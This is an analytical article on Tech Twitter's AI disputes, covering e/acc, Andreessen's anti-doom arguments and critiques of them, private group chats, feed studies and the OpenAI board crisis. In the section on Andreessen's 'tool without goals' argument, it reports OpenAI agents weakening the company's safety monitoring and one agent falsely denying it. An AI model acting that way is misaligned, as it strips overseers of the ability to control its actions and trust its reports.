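# Tech Twitter and the fight over AI: accelerationists, "doomers" and the tech right

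## What is Tech Twitter, and how does an argument spread there?

Tech Twitter is the loose community of startup founders, investors, engineers and pseudonymous posters who discuss technology, business and politics on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in July 2023. It has no formal membership; people count as part of it when others in it read and reply to them. Artificial intelligence has been one of its main subjects since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The sharpest disputes are over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and whether anyone should slow its development.

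A good deal of the posting is business. Founders want money before they have much to show, and investors want to hear about founders before other investors do. In *Social Is the New Financial*, Jin, Hitt and Wu matched startups' Twitter activity with funding records from the database Crunchbase, and found that startups that were active and more influential there were more successful at raising venture capital. They suggest that Twitter makes startups easier to find and gives investors more information to judge them by. This is an old correlation, and founders who charm investors may simply be good at Twitter too. Mainz University's *High-tech start-ups benefit from Twitter hype* reports on a related study, in which Tumasjan's team compared more than 400,000 tweets about 37 technologies with some 4,600 funding rounds from 2008 to 2017. They reasoned that a company with no product and no sales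 is very hard to value, so the mood on Twitter can affect the price.

Posting also helps with hiring and reputation, and it lets people in the industry bypass journalists, which they call "going direct". Newcomer's *The Unauthorized Story of Andreessen Horowitz* traces how a16z, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded, first courted reporters and then deliberately dropped them. The firm's former analyst Benedict Evans used to joke that it was a media company that made its money from venture capital. *What is New Media?* (Torenberg, Danco and colleagues, 2025) makes the firm's case that startups can now bypass the old media and the old sources of capital. *The New Rules of Media* (Andreessen, Horowitz and colleagues, 2026) discusses how founders can speak directly to customers, employees and the public. Both are promotional, so they are better evidence of what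 a16z wants than of whether going direct works.

The people who argue about AI on Tech Twitter fall into roughly five groups. Andreessen is the loudest of the investors, with about 2 million followers according to TORCH, a humanities research centre at Oxford. Two others who have worked at a16z, Erik Torenberg and Sriram Krishnan, matter more as hosts and conveners. The best-known accounts around Y Combinator, which funds and coaches new startups, belong to its president, Garry Tan, and its co-founder Paul Graham. "Beff Jezos" and "bayeslord" lead the pseudonymous posters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible. Staff of the AI labs also post, including chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

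People who warn about AI also argue on Tech Twitter, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Daniel Eth, a persistent critic of Andreessen. They are less like outsiders there than their opponents suggest. In *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Nadia Asparouhova recalls that tech people supported AI safety research for years, much as a financier might support the arts, without engaging with it very seriously. The dispute became serious when ChatGPT brought the subject to public attention.

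### How e/acc began

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the Beff Jezos account. His employer expected him to keep his work secret, and he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* that he opened an anonymous account to relieve the pressure of answering for everything he wrote. Early in the pandemic, he and the people behind a handful of other accounts, many of them also Big Tech employees, talked late into the night on Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms.

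In May 2022 Verdon announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) in a tweet that called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The name mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Part of that movement funds and staffs work on AI risk. The reception was mixed. Several users asked what e/acc was, the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, called its promoters "absolutely bonkers". Verdon has admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published on 10 July 2022, was more earnest and derived the movement's principles from physics.

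The movement reached people with money in 2023. Andreessen and Tan added "e/acc" to their profiles, and Torenberg had the two anonymous founders on his podcast, Moment of Zen, to debate AI safety. That October, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* named Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, as 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* recounts. Jezos's account, which began as a way of venting, had won the endorsement of one of the industry's best-known investors within a year and a half. The profile tag probably accounted for much of the movement's spread, since it was easy to add and every reader could see it.

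Forbes identified Verdon on 1 December 2023. By his account, its reporters compared recordings of his talks with his voice on Spaces, went through company filings and contacted his investors, who warned him, and he then confirmed the story. Forbes said that naming him was in the public interest. Verdon, who had just passed 50,000 followers, asked where the threshold for that lies. He argued that a pseudonym lets readers judge an idea without looking up its author's rank, and that his opponents now knew where to apply pressure. His argument has some merit, since many early e/acc posters hid their names because their employers might punish them. But his pseudonym also hid a commercial interest in the faster AI development he was urging, since he was the founder of Extropic, a startup building AI hardware in secret (Fortune, 2023).

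If Asparouhova is right, the e/acc tag didn't commit anyone to much. She describes e/acc as a "cultural mirror" (Verdon's own term was "meta philosophy") that reflected a change of mood across many subcultures. Tech people had scattered after the public turned on their industry around 2016. Some took up "progress studies", the study of why innovation slows down, while others joined the anti-establishment New Right or turned to local politics in San Francisco. She links these circles to e/acc more by temperament than by membership. Respondents to an informal Twitter poll of e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right, and Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, counted at least seven "forks" of the label. Both founders even said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, as long as it wasn't guided by fear.

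Asparouhova is a sympathetic observer, and one Twitter poll is weak evidence. Still, her reading explains why so many people outside AI took an interest, which a shared doctrine would not. It also means that "e/acc" in someone's profile is a poor guide to what they think about AI risk.

### Tags, memes and insults

One user called the tags "pronouns for tech people". Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, says in Santiago Cortés's reporting that a label lets people feel that they are doing something good and have a common enemy. People also label their opponents. A "doomer" is someone who thinks that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A "decel", short for decelerationist, is anyone who wants AI slowed or regulated, and "safetycel" is a variant. A poster who calls a proposal "decel" can dismiss it without saying what is wrong with it. John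 Coogan, who co-hosts the technology talk show TBPN, objected to this in November 2025, saying that pointing out a harm from a new technology doesn't make someone a decelerationist.

Posters adopt the tone that gets rewarded. Verdon told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that his persona was so intense because the algorithm amplifies intensity. The most typical form is the mocking quote post, in which the poster shares someone else's words with his own followers and adds a joke or a picture above them. Most of his followers therefore see the words mocked before they read them.

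Distrust of journalists is common throughout Tech Twitter. Srinivasan and Torenberg (2025), in *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media*, blame the collapse of newspapers' business model for clickbait and hostile coverage of technology. Verdon's unmasking gave people who share this view a new grievance.

### Andreessen and the Pope

On Friday 7 November 2025, Pope Leo XIV posted on X that the Catholic Church "calls all builders of #AI to cultivate moral discernment" in their work. Andreessen quote-posted it with a picture of a GQ journalist looking sceptical during her interview with the actress Sydney Sweeney. People who shared that picture used it to represent a humourless progressive scold. Anyone who knew the meme understood that Andreessen was calling the Pope a scold too, which he could do without disputing anything the Pope wrote.

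The criticism came from inside the community. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* credits a prominent user, growing_daniel, with starting it by replying "Don't mock the pope." The startup founder Daniel Francis wrote that Andreessen mostly funds "gambling apps, cheating apps, and bot farms". A pseudonymous poster called near said that Silicon Valley had entered a phase of performative cruelty, and that a public that hated the industry might one day regulate it to a halt. Andreessen deleted the post, then several days' worth of other posts, and unfollowed a number of people, including the musician Grimes, who had praised the Pope's message. By Monday the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, had put out a press release, *ICYMI* (2025), that cited the episode as proof of Big Tech's arrogance.

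People on Tech Twitter disagreed about why this meme in particular drew a backlash. Eth thought many people in tech had long disliked Andreessen but had been scared to say so until enough others did. A poster named Spor blamed the deleting and unfollowing, and thought the controversy would otherwise have blown over. Mike Solana, who edits the technology publication Pirate Wires, called the backlash status games and suspected that few of the Pope's defenders went to mass that Sunday. Gizmodo found no coherent line among the complaints and thought Andreessen's defenders, who included the Sequoia partner Shaun Maguire, might even have outnumbered his critics, though nobody seems to have counted. The backlash did make Andreessen delete the meme, but very little of it dealt with what the Pope had asked of AI developers.

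Leo had a bigger audience elsewhere. When his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, addressed AI in May 2026, admiring posts about it went viral, some from people who said they weren't Catholic. Fortune (2026) partly attributed this to a feeling, especially among the young, that few other leaders take the effects of AI seriously.

### The private group chats

Accounts of Tech Twitter's private group chats give some support to Eth's guess about fear. *The group chats that changed America* (Smith, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor, drew on interviews with roughly 20 members of Signal and WhatsApp groups where many people from Tech Twitter talk. Krishnan, later a White House adviser on AI, started a WhatsApp group called Build in spring 2020 with about a dozen Silicon Valley figures. Within a year he had launched dozens of groups, on subjects from design to AI. Torenberg separately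 set up WhatsApp groups for founders and more political ones on Signal. Andreessen appears throughout the report, and one correspondent had the impression that he spent half his life on a hundred chats at once.

The political group chats became more divided by ideology over time. One from the summer of 2020, called Everything Is Fine, included Andreessen, the conservative activist Chris Rufo and liberal writers who had signed an open letter in Harper's magazine. It fell apart in July 2021, after two members co-wrote a New York Times article against laws that restricted the teaching of critical race theory. In May 2022 Andreessen asked the academic Richard Hanania to make him a chat of "smart right-wing people". Chatham House, which Torenberg launched in the summer of 2024, is more politically mixed. It has about 300 members, including the billionaire Mark Cuban, a Democrat who spends much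 of his time there arguing with conservatives.

Group members try out an argument in private, find out who agrees, and then post similar arguments publicly. A reader on X who sees six well-known people take the same position in an afternoon will naturally assume these are six separate opinions. Thomas Chatterton Williams, a writer who was in one of the groups, told Smith that outsiders would think everyone had reached their conclusions independently. Smith's examples of this pattern are the new respectability of the monarchist writer Curtis Yarvin and a shared dislike of the reporter Taylor Lorenz.

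In April 2025 Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, told the investor Balaji Srinivasan in Chatham House that his view of China was "insane CCP thinking". When Smith emailed to ask about it, both men quickly posted on X that they were friends, and Lonsdale wrote that they would always be on the same side against "communists and lefty journalists". Although the disagreement was real, the two men showed their followers solidarity.

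Participants disagree about what the groups were for. In June 2023 Hanania left the one he had created, which he had come to see as a "vehicle for groupthink", though a friend of Andreessen's says Hanania was the one whose politics had shifted. Torenberg says he wanted Chatham House to be an exchange between left and right, but two conservative members described it as a way to move wavering centrists towards the Republicans. Andreessen says censorship drove people to hold these conversations in private, while another participant remembers writers deferring to the billionaires present.

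Smith calls the chats the single most important place where tech's realignment towards Donald Trump took shape. That is a strong claim to base on the memories of participants, who have good reason to think their own chats mattered, and most of the messages have been automatically deleted. The quarrels he describes are about employees' political demands, schools, China and tariffs, so it is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that arguments about AI risk spread by the same route.

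His most useful finding for readers of X may be about which opinions people hold back. In 2020 members felt that they couldn't voice conservative views on Twitter, and the groups gave them somewhere to do it. Musk then bought the platform and turned it to the right, and by April 2025 one participant was saying that "now the anti-Trump sentiment is what you're afraid to say on X". The balance of opinion visible on the platform wasn't a fair sample of what these people thought in either period.

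### What researchers have measured about reach

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) comes closest to measuring Tech Twitter itself. Bose picked ten accounts that tend to be upbeat about AI and work, including Altman, Tan and Graham, and ten that dwell on lost jobs. Each post's score was its likes, plus twice its reposts, plus one and a half times its quotes. In a sample of 96 posts from May 2026, the upbeat side scored 3.12 times as high on average. In a pooled sample of 763 posts, the ratio was 4.18. Bose still found a ratio of 2.69 after dividing each score by the logarithm of the account's follower count, and concluded that bigger audiences don't explain the gap.

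That correction barely accounts for audience size. The upbeat accounts averaged about 6.75 million followers and the job-loss accounts 725,000, a ninefold difference, but the correction uses the logarithms of those numbers, 15.7 and 13.5, which differ by only about 17%. Dividing by the follower counts themselves would reverse the result, giving the job-loss side roughly three times as much engagement per follower. The averages are also exactly what you would get from 49 posts by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, 12 by Altman and 35 by the journalist Trung Phan. If that is how the 96 posts break down, the comparison is between two famous executives and one writer. Other results that Bose reports also cast doubt on the gap. It fell just short of statistical significance in a regression that controlled for followers (p = 0.056), and it didn't appear in either a keyword search on X or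 a sample of 647 Reddit posts.

The experiments on X's feed provide much stronger evidence, although they are about politics in general. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on a randomly assigned feed. This was either the algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts for each user, or the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. It did not change which party they identified with. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people who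 had been shown conservative activists started following them and kept following them after the switch.

In the same study, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the other feed, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often and conservative posts 20% more often. Founders who post on X instead of going through the press are therefore using a platform where newspapers are at a disadvantage. The study did not count founders and investors separately, so it is unknown whether they gain the attention that newspapers lose.

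Smaller changes to the feed have had smaller effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people over ten days in 2024. On a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the other party, people who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) gave each participant a week on each kind of feed and found that the news they saw changed a lot but their attitudes changed little.

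All three feed experiments studied ordinary American users, and none asked about AI. They make it plausible that the design of X shifts what its users believe, including founders. But average effects on thousands of ordinary users are a poor guide to a community whose posts may matter mainly because a few hundred people at AI labs, venture funds and government offices read them. Nobody has run an experiment on those readers.

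## Which arguments against AI doom circulate there, and how well do they hold up?

Accelerationists on Tech Twitter mostly answer warnings about AI with jokes and labels, but a few have also explained their reasons at length, which makes those reasons easier to test. They are not all consistent with each other, since the founders of e/acc describe AI as the next stage of evolution, while Andreessen compares it to a toaster.

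### The argument from thermodynamics

The e/acc principles of July 2022 start from the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter behaves when something keeps supplying it with energy. As Beff Jezos and bayeslord read him, such matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). They build the rest on top of that:

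1. Living things copy themselves because more copies use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the physical tendency.
2. Intelligence speeds this up, because it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many people. Markets move resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence too.
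4. A population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness, a result that the biologist Ronald Fisher proved. Heavy regulation reduces variety and therefore slows adaptation.
5. People should help the process along, and so follow the "will of the universe" towards bigger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.

The physics supports the opening claim less well than it seems to. The theorem behind the claim compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards. In simplified form, P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to reverse. It doesn't follow that futures that produce more entropy are more likely, because a future's probability also depends on how easily matter can get there from its present state.

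The bigger problem is that the last step moves from what tends to happen to what people ought to do. A reader commenting under the post illustrates this with a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. He may be right about where her nutrients will go, but that is no reason to let her die. An accelerationist could answer that resisting nature is futile. But if the universe guarantees acceleration, nobody needs a movement to bring it about, and if it doesn't, people have a choice and need some other reason to choose acceleration.

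The argument also offers little comfort to anyone who fears human extinction. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. They say that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones, but they give no evidence for this, and conscious machines could replace humans too. Fisher's theorem doesn't help either, because it describes populations in which the unfit die out and the rest carry on, whereas humanity has only one civilisation.

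The text's best argument, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics, is that regulators work with crude models of a complicated system, information gets distorted on its way up to them, and a mistake at the top spreads everywhere. This is an old case for markets, and a good reason to distrust detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months. It works less well for harms that markets don't price. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, points out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, not because a "techno-capital machine" fixed it automatically.

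### A tool without goals

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, while AI is code that people build, own and control. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error", because it isn't alive and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". He also asks what testable hypothesis the worriers have and what would falsify it.

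Andreessen's challenge is a better argument than his toaster comparison. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder by an admirer of his on the blog of the venture capital firm Point Nine, jokes that his sentence about goals could win a prize for its number of questionable assumptions. The main one is that a system has to be alive to be dangerous. A chess program doesn't want anything in the human sense, but it will take your queen if that helps it win. Buterin gives the usual version of the worry, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a very capable system could come into conflict with people whatever its goal. He also says that everyone should be wary of speculative stories with this many steps.

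Andreessen is also inconsistent about what AI is. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs observes that Andreessen calls AI tutors "infinitely compassionate" early in the essay but later describes AI as only mathematics and code.

More evidence has appeared since 2023. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Later that month, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two incidents in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

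These cases are strong evidence against the claim that people simply control AI. They also answer part of Andreessen's challenge, because "agents will sometimes act against their operators' wishes" is a testable hypothesis that has turned out to be true. They are much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. An agent that switches off monitoring to finish a job isn't hostile to anyone, and a rate can't be calculated from 19 published cases without knowing how many times OpenAI's agents behaved. Still, anyone defending Andreessen's conclusion now has to argue that developers will keep such behaviour within bounds as the systems get stronger, because pointing out that AI isn't alive is no longer enough.

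### Delay costs lives

In the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen turned from the risks of AI to the harm of going without it. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reports his view that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. TechRadar quotes the passage that drew most attention, in which he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix. He argues that any slowing of AI will therefore lead to deaths, and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them "is a form of murder". His firm still promotes the essay, and in January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which the firm's two founders discuss it.

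The premise is right but limited. Buterin, who wants more caution about AI, agrees that delaying technology in general by even a decade does enormous harm, and thinks people died because regulators held up Covid tests and malaria vaccines. An early reply in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. That was a fair question then, but it is a weaker reply now that general-purpose models do scientific work themselves, because pausing the most capable models would slow some of that work.

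A better reply is that Andreessen counts the deaths a delay would cause but not the deaths it might prevent. If advanced AI would save 6 million lives a year (an invented figure), a one-year delay would lead to 6 million deaths. But if an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would also save p × f × 8 billion lives on average, where p is the probability of catastrophe and f is the share of that risk the delay removes.

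| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Share of the risk that the delay removes (f) | Expected lives saved | Lives lost | Net result of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 16 million | 6 million | 10 million saved |
| 10% | 0% | 0 | 6 million | 6 million lost |
| 0.1% | 2% | 160,000 | 6 million | about 5.8 million lost |

The delay breaks even when p × f is 0.075%. If the risk is 10%, the delay has to remove less than a hundredth of it; if the risk is 0.1%, it has to remove three quarters. So Andreessen's conclusion follows if he is right that the risk is negligible, but then it rests on the argument about goals, and the deaths from delay add nothing. His conclusion also follows if a delay would achieve nothing. A year's delay is worth far more if researchers use it to learn to control AI better than if they only wait, and f could even be negative if a less careful developer takes the lead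 in the meantime.

The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would favour caution. It also treats extinction as no worse than a very large number of deaths, and assumes that p can be sensibly estimated, which many people on both sides doubt. But Andreessen can't avoid the comparison by using the word "murder". If blocking a life-saving technology is a form of murder, releasing one with a real chance of killing everyone must be at least as bad.

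### Safety talk as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when established firms shape the rules to keep competitors out. Andreessen's version of the charge borrows an economists' story about the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. Baptists wanted the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In his essay, Andreessen casts people who fear an AI catastrophe as the Baptists ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source software. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison a month later on a podcast that a16z sponsors.

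He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but by his account the big banks co-opted the law and have since grown much larger. In his view the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. This is a serious argument because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. But he departs from it a few pages later, when he calls concern about AI risk a cult and says that the field's professionals are "paid to be doomers".

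David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the charge against the AI developer Anthropic in October 2025, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which he thought was "gambling with our lives". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". This is a much bigger claim than Andreessen's, which was that companies exploit sincere believers, and it would need much better evidence.

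*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers this bigger claim. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, begins with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up millions too.

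Alexander also shows that some company leaders had these worries long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he was worried that companies would neglect safety in an arms race.

This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere and that companies didn't invent it. Safety researchers have also criticized Anthropic, the supposed beneficiary of that fear, and some of them signed a November 2026 statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The survey can't show that the researchers are right, and those who worry most may have been more willing to answer it.

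But Alexander's reply doesn't refute Andreessen's original charge, because sincere people can still ask for rules that protect big companies. To show that Amodei meant what he said, Alexander recounts that in 2017 Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might help build a coalition of AI labs that would work with an international body resembling NATO. Andreessen could read the same plan as a proposal for a cartel, and both of them could be right. Whether a rule would entrench big companies depends on what it costs, who has to comply and whom it exempts, not on the motives of the people who proposed it.

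### Concentrated power and China

Andreessen's last argument is that regulation puts AI in the wrong hands. In his 2023 essay, he writes that code and mathematics spread so easily that stopping them would take a world government that monitored every computer. He also argues that China would carry on, and he calls a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk of all. He applies Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War, "We win, they lose," to this contest.

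In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. On X, Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The release supported his view that American rules can't contain AI. *d/acc* (2025), Buterin's follow-up essay, draws a related lesson from an earlier DeepSeek model that cost about $6 million to train: a law that applies only above a certain training cost can go out of date very quickly.

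However, the analogy is awkward for an opponent of government involvement, because the United States responded to Sputnik by founding NASA and the military research agency ARPA. Andreessen's two aims also conflict. He wants America to dominate, but he also wants open-source AI to spread without any barriers, and two days before the Sputnik post he had called R1 "a profound gift to the world". Software that everyone can download doesn't keep anyone ahead for long, and the usual ways of staying ahead, such as export controls, give governments more power over AI. If the danger is that nobody can control the most advanced systems, it also matters less which country builds them first.

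Buterin shares the worry about concentrated power but reaches a different conclusion. He distrusts plans to save the world that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power", and fears that AI could let a five-person board keep a whole country under its control. He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, although he considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster. His followers seem to share his worry about concentrated power. In nine small polls in 2023, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group with a ten-year head start. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one.

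This result is striking for opponents of regulation because it shows that people can fear monopoly and still prefer a delay to a monopoly. But the respondents chose to answer Buterin's polls and had only those two options.

He doesn't share some accelerationists' hope that competition among many AIs will automatically keep them all in check. Keeping any one group from dominating Ethereum has taken deliberate work, and an AI that can improve itself might pull ahead before anyone could react. His alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants developers to speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters, vaccines that can be made quickly and secure software, so that people could be safer without having to trust whoever is in charge.

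Buterin was especially persuaded by AI safety advocates' criticism that there isn't time to build all these defences if superintelligence is only about six years away. So in 2025 he added measures to slow AI development. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies couldn't favour one company or country.

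This would still give three organisations an off switch for the industry, which is in tension with d/acc's commitment to decentralisation. Buterin puts tighter limits on how they could use it than on who holds it. He also admits that people will disagree about which technologies are defensive. Even so, d/acc is a counterexample to the idea that anyone who fears concentrated power must oppose slowing AI down.

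### More than two camps

Arguments on X tend to sort people into accelerationists and doomers. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) describes a similar division between people who want AI paused or heavily restricted and optimists who oppose limits. It notes that both sides nevertheless think AI is powerful enough to decide the fate of civilisation. A separate group of critics, many of them academics, dismissed both positions as "AI hype".

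Several people in this dispute fit neither side. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects to nearly every page of Andreessen's essay, including what it says about war, art and the quality of people's jobs. The researchers in Alexander's survey build AI, but most of them want more work on safety. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credits Buterin with a position that goes beyond "stop" or "go faster" and combines ideas that people often think are in tension.

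The labels don't reflect these distinctions very well. In January 2025, Buterin noted that some people who called themselves d/acc described their focus as "OFFENSE".

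## Did Tech Twitter decide the OpenAI board crisis or the fate of SB 1047?

The accelerationists on Tech Twitter got what they wanted in two big fights over AI. Sam Altman returned to run OpenAI within five days of the board firing him in November 2023, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024. But people with much more direct power wanted the same results. Posts on X probably helped OpenAI's staff organise against the board. There is less evidence that the posts influenced the governor.

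### OpenAI, 17 to 22 November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the for-profit company that sold ChatGPT. Its six members were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner, and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the EA movement. Most of this timeline comes from Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written on the fourth day:

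- **Friday 17 November:** The board fired Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman quit in solidarity.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Altman and Brockman negotiated over a possible return. The board instead made Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive.
- **Monday 20 November:** Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and Brockman a new research division to run. Sutskever apologised for his part in the firing. By mid-afternoon more than 95% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the two men came back.
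- **Tuesday and Wednesday:** The two sides reached a deal, and Altman returned as chief executive.

Founders and investors on X condemned the board almost unanimously. *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) collected some of their posts. Andreessen wrote "E/acc!" on the Saturday afternoon. He also reposted a thread that led back to Matt Parlmer, a founder who told "doomer people" that they had "shot [their] shot with this ridiculous stunt". Beff Jezos replied to Parlmer that effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate and subvert, and advised people to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly". David Sacks wanted Altman reinstated, the board filled with founders and investors, and the nonprofit turned into an ordinary company.

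OpenAI's employees answered Altman with heart emojis, and then hundreds of them posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Musk was the main exception to this support for Altman. He linked to an anonymous letter that accused Altman and Brockman of deceit, and commented that its concerns seemed "worth investigating".

Andreessen and Parlmer assumed that doomers had fired an accelerationist. Early press reports suggested the same, but Shear posted on X that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had already told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication. Neither man had taken part in the decision, so their denials are weak evidence. The directors' testimony is better evidence, and it came out in a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit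 mission.

In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says under oath that he sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo. It began by saying that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that he set his executives against each other. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The rumours on X that one alarming product or discovery set off the firing are therefore unlikely to be true.

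Toner testified similarly at the trial in May 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her as saying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), reporting from the courtroom in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, noted that she also said she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Altman testified that he is honest. The jury rejected Musk's suit, but the suit concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict didn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

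The memo has weaknesses as evidence. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people in them. He now says the episode taught him that first-hand knowledge is important. But Murati has since made much the same complaint under oath. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another.

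Safety was also relevant. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). A board responsible for keeping AI development safe has a particular reason to care if its chief executive misleads people about safety reviews. Sutskever remembers Toner telling executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. He says that the same weekend, the other directors were much more open than he was to a merger with Anthropic, under Anthropic's leadership.

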